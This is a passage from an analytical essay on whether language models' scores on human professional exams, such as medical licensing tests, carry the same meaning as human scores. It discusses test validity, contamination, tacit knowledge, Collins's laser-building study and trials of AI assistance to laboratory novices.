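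Because the conditions apply to tasks, a person can meet them in one part of a job and not in another. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. Both outsiders and the professionals themselves find it hard to see where the expertise ends.

Feedback also affects whether experts know their own limits. In Klein's experience, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge questions outside their competence, and they know who could answer them better. Kahneman had studied people such as psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get good feedback on their short-term judgments but only late and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. Success at the short-term tasks can make them overconfident about the long-term ones.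 Klein and Kahneman agree that an expert's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is correct.

Regularity in a field and good feedback both help to explain accuracy and a sense of one's limits. That is a reason to expect the two traits to go together in fields with both conditions, and to expect that people elsewhere will more often have one without the other.

### Exam scores and patients

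Shanteau counts medicine as a mixed field, and it has unusually good data on whether exam scores predict professional outcomes. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) linked 1,744 American doctors' scores on the three-step licensing exam to the records of their 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania, who had one of five conditions, such as pneumonia or a stroke. After adjusting for characteristics of the patients, doctors and hospitals, they found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 6% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). About 27 of every 1,000 patients died in hospital, so a 6% reduction would bring that to about 25.

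That is a small effect, though it would matter across a whole health system. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals. Even an exam that perfectly measured everything that makes one doctor safer than another could not explain more than that 5%. The study came from researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that the exam works.

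A larger study supports the same conclusion. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared new doctors' scores on a specialist exam with the ratings they received at the end of their training. ABIM, the board that sets the exam, also describes the study in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). Across nearly 7,000 doctors and half a million hospital stays, higher exam scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions, while the ratings predicted neither. This is surprising, because the ratings are supposed to reflect how a doctor works with real patients. Either the traits that the exam misses have little effect on whether patients survive, or the ratings measure those traits badly.

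*Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* is more sceptical of exams. It cites a systematic review in which licensing exam scores barely correlated with supervisors' ratings and other assessments, and objects that patients' outcomes depend on a team, not on one doctor's score. That objection is fair, but the low correlation with ratings is harder to interpret because supervisors' ratings did not predict deaths in Gray and colleagues' study.

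The strongest link between exams and practice concerns misconduct and other serious problems. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) matched doctors' marks on five British postgraduate exams with later sanctions by the General Medical Council. These sanctions range from a warning to removal from the medical register. Sanctioned doctors had scored 0.68 standard deviations lower on average than other doctors. If marks follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the other doctors scored higher than the average sanctioned doctor. Doctors near the bottom (the 2.5th percentile) were about 12 times more likely to be sanctioned than doctors near the top (the 97.5th). But most low scorers were not sanctioned during the study period, since only 1.62% of all registered doctors were.

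Two of the five exams were clinical, including one in which candidates spend three hours seeing actors who play patients. The clinical exams predicted sanctions significantly better than the written ones, and each kind added information that the other lacked. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that the psychological processes involved in studying and practising medicine at a high level resemble those behind good conduct. This would explain why a written exam predicts behaviour that it doesn't test. But the clinical exams' better predictions suggest that written marks don't capture everything relevant.

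All of these results are about doctors. We would need separate evidence to show that the bar exam, on which GPT-4 did well, predicts how effective a lawyer will be.

### What happens to the people who fail

Studies of licensed doctors leave out people who failed the licensing exam, since they are not allowed to practise. This omission, called restriction of range, lowers the observed correlation. Height helps in basketball, for example, but it is much less useful for telling who is best among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall.

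Let *r* be the correlation among all candidates, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among those who passed, divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy at every score, the correlation among those who passed is

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose *r* is 0.50 and only the top half pass. If scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.60, and the correlation among those who passed is about 0.33. The variance explained falls from 25% to 11%, although the exam is as good as before.

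Abulela and colleagues acknowledge that restriction of range probably makes their result an underestimate. It affects their odds ratio too, because they measured scores in standard deviations among the doctors in the study, which cover fewer points than standard deviations among all candidates. Estimating the size of the correction requires an assumption about how people who failed would have treated patients. Wakeford and colleagues' data are less restricted because they used marks from each doctor's first attempt, including failed attempts. They found that the log odds of a sanction fell steadily as marks rose, across the whole range, with no point above which higher marks stopped predicting fewer sanctions.

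Restriction of range also limits what these studies can show about passing. Muasher-Kerwin, Hughes and Sanatizadeh write in *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* that passing a licensing exam "ensures practitioner competence and patient safety". One of their sources is an earlier analysis of the same Pennsylvania data, which compares doctors who passed with higher scores to doctors who passed with lower scores. Passing may well have the effect they describe, but a study that includes no doctors who failed cannot establish it.

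### The strength of the human bundle

The most direct test would be to measure all six traits in the same people and see how strongly they correlate. The evidence above is more piecemeal, and what it lets us presume depends on the field. A layperson who learns that a weather forecaster is accurate can reasonably presume that the forecaster is also well calibrated and knows when to refer a question to someone else. Chess, physics and engineering meet the same conditions of regularity and feedback, so the traits plausibly go together fairly closely there too, although Chi's list of experts' failings includes overconfidence even in strong fields.

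The traits of expertise go together less closely in medicine. A doctor with higher exam scores is probably somewhat safer and less likely to face sanctions, and published studies understate this relationship because of restriction of range. But high scores aren't a strong reason to trust a doctor's stated probabilities, and years of experience don't justify much confidence in the doctor's care. In clinical psychology and long-term political forecasting, even extensive knowledge is a poor reason to expect reliable or accurate judgments.

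Premise 2 therefore holds only in a modest form. People's exam scores are evidence of the other expert traits, but a score by itself is weak evidence of any particular one. Much of people's trust in a licensed doctor must rest on the years of supervised work and the clinical exams required for the licence.

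## Does an exam score mean the same for a model as for a person?

People who rely on a doctor's exam scores can assume the doctor has also done years of supervised work. A model can take the same exam without ever having seen a patient, so it is unclear whether its score supports the same conclusions.

### From a score to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats the use of a test as an argument. Someone who relies on a score should state what they infer from it and then check each inference. A primer, *Validation of educational assessments*, explains the usual chain of four inferences:

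1. **Scoring:** the mark for each answer captures how well the candidate did on that item.
2. **Generalisation:** the total reflects how the candidate would do across the whole subject, including on items that did not come up.
3. **Extrapolation:** performance on the exam reflects performance in real work.
4. **Decision:** the expected performance is a good enough reason to act, for instance by granting a licence.

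Suppose a graduate passes a multiple-choice licensing exam. Scoring is straightforward if the answer key is correct. Generalisation is plausible because the exam has hundreds of items from many specialties, so a graduate who does well would probably do well on a different selection. The Pennsylvania study gives some support for extrapolation, since patients of doctors with higher scores had slightly lower mortality. The decision to license the graduate also rests on the medical degree that the licensing board requires.

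When a model passes the same exam, scoring works as before, because the examiner checks its answers against the same key. Generalisation needs more checking, since the model may have seen some of the items in training or may answer differently when the wording changes. Extrapolation loses most of its support. The Pennsylvania data relate doctors' scores to their patients' deaths, and all of those doctors had clinical training, so the data cannot show what the same score means without that training. The decision is then harder to justify too, because the model has not met the licensing board's other requirements.

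*Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* warns that validity evidence does not "travel" with a test to a new population or use. This general rule in testing isn't specific to machines. For example, evidence that an exam identifies students who are ready to pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using the exam to license paediatricians. If evidence about students doesn't automatically apply to residents a few years older, there is even less reason to assume it applies to software.

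Samuel Messick developed a unified theory of validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Testers usually take from his work two ways a score can mislead. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test samples too little of the construct, meaning what it is supposed to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something else affects the scores. A written medical exam underrepresents clinical competence because candidates never have to get a history from a confused patient. Its scores contain irrelevant variance if slow readers run out of time or if candidates can guess answers from how the options look.

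When an exam leaves out a skill such as taking a patient's history, the omission matters less for people than for models, because medical graduates have usually learned the skill anyway. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, real clinical decisions require doctors to gather information in sequence, interpret conflicting evidence and recognise uncertainty, and models perform much less uniformly when a test includes these demands. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital system, tested 21 models and found that they diagnosed well when given comprehensive information but were weaker at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right on an exam in prenatal diagnosis, but on the exam's clinical case questions even the best model was up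 to 25 percentage points behind the chief physician.

Developers of AI benchmarks often publish no evidence for these inferences. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 38% of the benchmarks took items from human exams or other existing sources, and only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many developers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a school mathematics competition, to show how reusing an exam can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how it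 does with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

### How much a pass changes

Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and 300 of them are competent. If 90% of the competent candidates and 20% of the rest pass, the 410 who pass will include 270 competent people and 140 others. About 66% of those who pass are then competent, compared with 30% of all candidates.

Now suppose 1,000 AI systems take the exam, and again 300 are competent, but competent and incompetent systems pass equally often. If 90% of each group pass, 270 of the 900 systems that pass will be competent, which is still 30%. In this case a pass is no evidence of competence, even though far more systems than people passed.

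The second case is an extreme assumption, and it is unlikely to be exactly true because a system that knew no medicine would fail. Real models presumably fall between the two cases. If 60% of the incompetent systems passed, for example, 39% of the systems that passed would be competent.

The same calculation is easier to do with odds. To get the odds that a candidate who passed is competent, multiply the odds before the exam by the ratio of the two pass rates:

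(300 / 700) × (0.90 / 0.20) ≈ 1.93

Odds of 1.93 to 1 equal a probability of 66%. If competent and incompetent systems pass equally often, the ratio of their pass rates is 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds. A harder exam therefore helps only if a larger proportion of incompetent systems than of competent ones fail it.

The share of people who were competent before the exam also matters. If medical schools had trained 900 of the 1,000 people to be competent, about 98% of those who passed would be competent. Nobody has established what share of models are competent doctors.

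### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if, among candidates who have equally much of the trait, group membership makes no difference to how they answer. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the formal definition. Let *X* be a candidate's answers, ξ the underlying trait, *g* the group and *F* the probability distribution of the answers. Invariance requires that, for every level *y* of the trait,

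*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*)

A test can be invariant even if groups have different average scores. If nurses know more about wound care than accountants do, they should score higher on a test of it. Invariance fails if a nurse and an accountant who know the same amount about wound care have different chances of getting the items right.

Testers can also check single items for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from two groups with the same level of the trait have different chances of answering an item correctly. Two overall scores of 90% are then hard to compare, because the candidates may have lost marks for different reasons.

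Images in exam questions may affect people and models differently. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, tested models on 7,485 items from exams held between 2019 and 2024. On the exam that German students take after their second year, the students' average accuracy was 7 percentage points lower on items with images than on text-only items. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy was 17 points lower, GPT-5.4's was 7 points lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was only 2 points lower. But Gemini made so few errors on text-only items that its error rate was still seven times as high on items with images, while the students' error rate was about a quarter higher. These results suggest differential item functioning, at least for Claude, but a formal test would need to match students and models on medical knowledge, which Cirkel and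 colleagues did not do.

Sühr and colleagues think that people who treat scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in a model are making a mistake about what kind of thing they are measuring. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead. They have two main arguments:

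- **Population mismatch.** Test developers choose and calibrate items using answers from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. The relationship between the items and the trait need not be the same for language models, which do not belong to that population.
- **Construct mismatch.** Even if the items behaved similarly, the trait itself might not apply. Psychologists arrived at their model of personality by studying people, whose behaviour depends on their bodies and social lives. Different traits may be better at describing how models behave.

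Population mismatch is a serious problem for exam parity, and it can be tested. The objection from construct mismatch is more convincing for personality, Sühr and colleagues' main example, than for professional skill. We can define clinical competence, for example, by how well patients do. If a system diagnosed and treated patients as safely as a good doctor, it would be odd to deny that it was competent because it had no body or social life.

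The best reply to both arguments is that an exam score can be useful even if it doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Suppose researchers measured how well many models did real clinical work and found that those with higher exam scores did better. They could then use exam scores to predict how well new models would do that work, whatever the scores mean for graduates. The data from models would provide the missing support for extrapolating from exam scores to clinical work. One obstacle is finding enough independent models. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a small number of pre-trained models.

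Sühr and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings are useful but reply that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models learn from very different data, so a model that beats experts on one set of questions may not beat them on another. This is a good objection to the claim that a model has overtaken experts in general, but a weaker objection to the claim that one model is better than a similar model with a lower score.

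### Which questions are hard

A formal test of invariance needs each candidate's answers, which exam authorities rarely publish. But they sometimes publish the share of candidates who got each item right. Researchers can use these figures to check whether people and models tend to get the same items wrong.

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of AI models on 839 valid items from the exams that Spain held in January 2026 for places in specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The configurations were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral prompt and an "expert" prompt. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the items correctly. The average candidate got 65% in medicine, 61% in pharmacy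 and 56% in nursing, with blank answers counted as wrong.

Across the 828 items with complete data, the share of candidates who answered correctly had a rank correlation of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45) with the share of configurations that did. Rank correlation measures how similarly two groups order the items.

A ceiling effect causes some of the mismatch. All 12 configurations got the same 668 of the 828 items right, so most items tied as the easiest for models. These ties lower the correlation even if people and models find the same things difficult. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated results in which each item had one difficulty, shared by people and models, and the models had more ability by the same amount on every item.

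Their simulation works with log odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An item that half of the candidates get right has log odds of 0, and one that a quarter get right has log odds of about −1.1. If the models' advantage adds 3 to each, the log odds become 3 and 1.9, so a model has a 95% chance of getting the easier item right and an 87% chance on the harder one. Models do much better than people on both items but still fail the harder one more often. The researchers chose the advantage that reproduced the models' actual average score.

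Under these assumptions, the expected correlation was 0.63, and none of the 2,000 simulations produced one as low as 0.40. The simulations also predicted that all 12 configurations would correctly answer about 51 of the items that fewer than half of the candidates got right, but the actual number was 147. The models' advantage over people therefore varied across items and was unusually large on some that people found hard.

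This is evidence that the items rank differently in difficulty for people and models, but it does not prove that the exam measures a different trait in models. It counts against the idea that models have the same advantage on every item, though another account with a single underlying ability might still fit. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not tell a consistent failure from an unlucky answer. The 12 configurations are closely related and come from two companies, so they are much less informative than 12 independent candidates would be. National totals also cannot show how closely two groups of people would agree about which items are hard, and students from different universities may disagree too.

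Models are somewhat more like people in the mistakes they make. When a configuration got an item wrong, it chose the candidates' most popular wrong answer 63.7% of the time. If it had chosen among the wrong options in proportion to their popularity with candidates, the figure would have been 64.9%. The difference is well within the margin of error. Models may share some human misconceptions, or the popular wrong answers may just be the most plausible ones.

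The German exams give similar results on a larger set of items. Cirkel and colleagues found correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 between student and model difficulty on the two exams, using about 3,200 text-only items from each. On the later exam, 197 items were hard for students, with at most 30% answering correctly, and 323 were missed by at least two of the leading models. Only 40 items were in both groups. However, the best model scored about 99% on these exams' text-only items, and Cirkel and colleagues did not simulate the effect of this ceiling, so the low correlations alone are weak evidence.

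To learn how items that are hard only for models differ from those that are hard only for students, Cirkel and colleagues had five of the tested models describe samples of the items, without telling them how the samples were chosen. On the later exam, the items that were hard only for models tended to be about choosing an appropriate next step in a realistic case, sometimes with a legal or ethical aspect, while those that were hard only for students tended to require narrow facts or recognition of specific patterns. If this is correct, a high total score could hide weaknesses in the decisions that a doctor has to make at work. But no human coder checked the descriptions. The models also weren't told that the questions came from German licensing exams, which may have made the legal questions harder for them.

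### Memorised questions and shortcuts

Memorisation could explain both a high score and an unusual order of difficulty, because a model that has memorised a question can reproduce an obscure fact as easily as a familiar one. It would also make the score a less reliable guide to how the model would do on other questions, since the exam would no longer be a fair sample of what it can do. GPT-4's results on old and new coding problems show that this can happen.

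Public medical questions are especially likely to appear in training data. Cirkel and colleagues cite a finding that 99.21% of the test questions in MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, overlapped with a large public collection of training text. But the check looked for matching eight-word sequences, and a match doesn't show that the text included the answer or that any particular model memorised it.

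The German institute that sets the licensing exams restricts access to its questions, which makes memorisation less likely. Cirkel and colleagues also tested for memorisation in two ways. First, they compared spring and autumn 2024 exam scores for three models whose training data ended between the two exams. If these models had relied heavily on memorised questions, they should have done worse in the autumn. Their scores fell by between 0.1 and 3.4 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Some models whose training data extended past both exams had similar drops, so the autumn exam was probably a little harder. Second, the researchers compared accuracy across all the exams from 2019 to 2024 and found no consistent advantage on older ones, which have had more time to spread online.

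These results make it unlikely that word-for-word memorisation explains most of the models' success on the German exams. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because some of the confidence intervals included drops of 7 points or more. Models may also have learned from paraphrased questions on revision websites, though human students use those sites too. García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not test the Spanish exams for contamination, and although those exams were recent, the models could have seen similar questions from earlier years.

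A model can also get the right answer through a shortcut, a superficial cue that would be useless with a real patient. Multiple-choice exams often contain such cues because question writers take more care to make the right answer precise, which can make it longer. To test how much these cues help, García-Hidalgo and colleagues trained a simple classifier with no medical knowledge on 11 features, such as the length and position of each option and the words it shared with the question. The classifier chose the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Always choosing the longest option worked just as well, at 34.6%.

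These cues are much too weak to account for a score of 94.8%. The models did slightly better on items that the classifier got right (93.2% accuracy, against 91.7% on the rest), but human candidates also found those items easier. After adjusting for difficulty, García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that the models relied on the cues. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04). The models could still have used subtler patterns, such as a phrase that usually goes with a particular diagnosis. It is hard to say when using such a pattern is a shortcut, because experienced doctors also recognise diagnoses from typical combinations of words and symptoms.

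### Changing the questions

Researchers can also look for memorisation and shortcuts by altering questions that a model has already answered correctly. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, did this with eight models and four sets of medical questions. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in December 2025, with a fifth set added. It tests three assumptions that examiners make about people:

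| Assumption | Change to the question | Further change |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate applies knowledge and has not just memorised the answer. | Shuffle the options. | Expand the list to 26 options. |
| The candidate gives the same answer when the form of the question changes. | Turn the question into a true-or-false judgment about one option. | Remove the other options from view. |
| The candidate notices when no option is correct. | Replace the right answer with "None of the above". | Remove that option too, and mention the possibility only in the instructions. |

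Large models mostly kept their answers when Wen and colleagues shuffled the options, though a longer list of options made some of them less consistent. Small models changed their answers much more often, which suggests that they had memorised where the right answer was or had relied on the original set of options. The small models did better on true-or-false versions of the questions, and Wen and colleagues conclude that they had much of the knowledge but did not always apply it. That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question and at most a quarter of the time on the original questions.

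Every model had substantial trouble when the right answer was missing. When only the instructions mentioned that there might be no correct option, most models responded appropriately less than 40% of the time. The same models had answered the original versions of these questions correctly, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. A model that picks the most plausible option would do well on the original exam but fail on the altered questions.

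Wen and colleagues conclude that all three assumptions fail. The evidence against the first is weak for large models, since shuffling made little difference to them. The study also provides only limited evidence about measurement invariance, because no people answered the altered questions. Wen and colleagues expect people would do well on them, but acknowledge that people aren't perfectly consistent. Human candidates who have learned that one of the listed options is nearly always right might also choose a wrong one when the right one is missing.

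The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. In all three settings, models were more consistent on the sets of questions where their original accuracy was higher. This partly supports the rival view that high scores and other expert traits go together, although a higher score did not guarantee that a model would detect when the right answer was missing.

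## Can a system trained on text have know-how that was never written down?

Language models learn mostly from text, and professionals can't put everything they know into words. A surgeon can write a chapter on tying knots, but no hospital would let someone who had only read it operate. If part of an expert's skill is never described in writing, a model might match surgeons on a written exam and still lack that part. But a model might also learn from examples of skilled work, even if nobody has described the skill.

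### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He was arguing against "intellectualism", the view that knowing how is just a matter of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses several of his arguments, of which the most famous is a regress:

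1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a fact about how to do it.
2. Considering a fact is itself something that a person can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So she must first consider another fact, about how to consider the first one, and so on without end.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. The usual reply is that people can use a fact without considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because she knows this opens the door, but she doesn't have to think about that fact.

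Ryle also argued that no set of facts would turn a stupid player into a clever one. A swimming instructor might point at a swimmer and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner would then know a true fact about how to swim, but still wouldn't be able to swim.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. In simplified form, their view is that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. To explain why a beginner could know this fact and still drown, intellectualists add that a swimmer must know it under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning that she thinks of the method in a way that can guide her movements. Critics find this notion obscure, and Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) that it does not solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the notion by comparing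 it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations a machine can execute. On her account, anyone who represents a task practically can carry out each part of it.

Both sides of the debate over whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge agree that a person can learn what a swimming manual says and still be unable to swim. A written exam could therefore miss know-how whichever side is right.

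The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face without being able to say how. This is a problem for anyone who tries to program a skill by writing down its rules, as the Dreyfus brothers said of expert systems. But language models don't need anyone to write down the rules. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its errors, which is more like practice than like reading a manual. A model learns to write grammatical English without a list of grammatical rules, much as children learn to speak.

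In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, meaning implicit rules that causally affect what a system does. Davies denied that neural networks could have such knowledge, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). Budding's claim is about how a model works inside, so even if it is right, it wouldn't show whether the model has picked up a particular surgeon's or chemist's know-how.

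### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by why people have not put it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. They may want to keep it secret, assume everyone already has it, or not realise it matters. Text can carry this knowledge once someone writes it down. However, *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) points out that scientists keep producing more of it as they try new things. A model that learns only from text would therefore tend to lag at the frontier of a field.

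Somatic tacit knowledge, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. Collins thinks that physics could in principle fully explain balancing, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use the equations while riding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down, not just too long to write down. Either way, a model with no body can't ride a bicycle, however well it describes balancing. This limit matters more in surgery, which requires skilled hands, than in tax advice, which mostly doesn't.

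Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. A cyclist in traffic needs balance, but also a sense of what drivers expect of her, which differs between countries. In a review of Collins's book on the subject, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and sees individuals as parasites that feed on it. Text contains some of this knowledge, since people constantly write about their customs, but a reader would miss whatever the members of a group say to each other and never write down.

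Collins does not think tacit knowledge is mysterious. In a passage quoted on a course page called *Collins*, he compares people who act without explicit rules to his cat, which hunts without knowing any rules about hunting. If a cat can have know-how without rules, we can't deny that a machine has know-how just because nobody gave it rules. Collins's doubts about language models mainly concern whether they have access to the groups in which people learn.

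### Building a laser from the literature

Collins developed these ideas partly by studying how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their scientists (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The laser was a good choice for the study because it either works or doesn't, so it is easy to tell whether someone has learned to build one.

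Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at one. Four of the 12 transfers of information that Collins traced involved a person moving for a long period. Twice, scientists tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. A British group outside the seven built a seemingly exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

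Written instructions fell short partly because of secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. As Collins and Thorne explain, the wire from a heavy capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, or the laser would not work. Scientists with a working laser had kept the wire short by mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, because the diagram showed what to connect but not how long the wire should be. Scientists only later understood and wrote down why the wire had to be short.

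They could also believe that a detail mattered when it did not. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to make them this way found it impossible. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other, an American laboratory, with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

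The study is good evidence that relational tacit knowledge exists and can be decisive, but weaker evidence that some knowledge can never be written down, since scientists did eventually write about the short wire. Collins also acknowledges that a new experimental field was unusually well suited to his argument. Even so, detailed instructions did not remove the need for contact. One later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but when an American group tried to follow it, they first phoned the authors to check the measurements.

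The articles published by 1970 did not mention that a TEA laser's wire had to be short, so a model trained on them that year could not have learned it from them. Training data today can include decades of later writing about these lasers, including Collins's, so a current model's instructions to a builder might well include this advice.

### Talking like a practitioner

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as practitioners do. People gain interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with practitioners. Collins spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and learned to discuss their field without doing research in it.

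To test interactional expertise, Collins and Evans used a version of the imitation game, which Alan Turing had proposed as a test for machines. A judge from the field reads answers from a practitioner and from someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. In 2006, nine gravitational-wave physicists compared Collins's answers with those of a real physicist. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In another experiment, colour-blind people were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, presumably because they had heard others talk about colour all their lives. People with normal vision were worse at pretending to be colour-blind.

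These results show that someone can talk convincingly about an activity without being able to do it. Exam parity resembles interactional expertise in that an examiner also sees only words. But a judge in an imitation game can ask anything that might expose a pretender, including questions of taste and judgment that have no official answer, while an exam may require calculations that a good conversationalist could not do. A model could therefore have exam parity and lose an imitation game, or the reverse.

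In some fields, the work is done in writing. A correct proof or a working computer program is a contribution whoever writes it, so the distinction between writing about the work and doing it is of little use in judging what a model can do in these fields. It matters most in fields such as surgery and laboratory science, where words are only part of the job. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines could contribute to what they call hypernormal science, such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree on methods and make progress by solving many similar puzzles.

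### Questions about laboratory work

The written questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are meant to cover practical know-how that people learn in the laboratory and seldom find in a textbook. Virologists wrote the questions, which are about troubleshooting experiments and often include images.

Whoever writes a test question about tacit knowledge has to put the answer into words, so a written test can cover relational tacit knowledge that someone has now made explicit, but not the manual skill to act on it. The test is still informative if its questions stay private, because a model that answers them correctly must have found the know-how elsewhere or worked it out.

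OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives models' scores on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that helped develop the test. Every model OpenAI compared scored above the human average of 40%, and o3 scored highest.

The same models did worse than experts on another set of 108 questions. Each question described a laboratory protocol with a serious error, gave the result of following that protocol, and asked how to fix it. OpenAI had changed these questions from multiple-choice to open-ended to make them harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience had a median score of 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. All the models scored lower than both. The two sets of questions differ in too many ways to say why the models beat people on only one of them, but the results suggest that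 models that beat people on one test of troubleshooting may not do so on another.

Models have improved since then. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models now outperform experts on several such benchmarks. They add that the benchmarks do not test hands-on skill, which they studied in a laboratory trial.

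### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five synthetic biology tasks, with as many attempts as they liked. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The people who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in.

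The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the group with models did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

This does not show that the models were useless. So few people succeeded that the ratio between the two success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

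Other results favoured the models slightly. In the cell culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the group with models finished about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and more people in the group with models completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

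The trial measured whether know-how reached a novice, not whether the model had it. For a model to help, the novice had to ask a useful question, the model had to answer correctly, and the novice had to understand the answer and carry it out by hand. At least some of the failures were due to the models, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials in the molecular cloning task, even though that task comes from the science that Collins and Thorne consider suitable for machines. But novices may also have missed errors that an experienced biologist would have caught.

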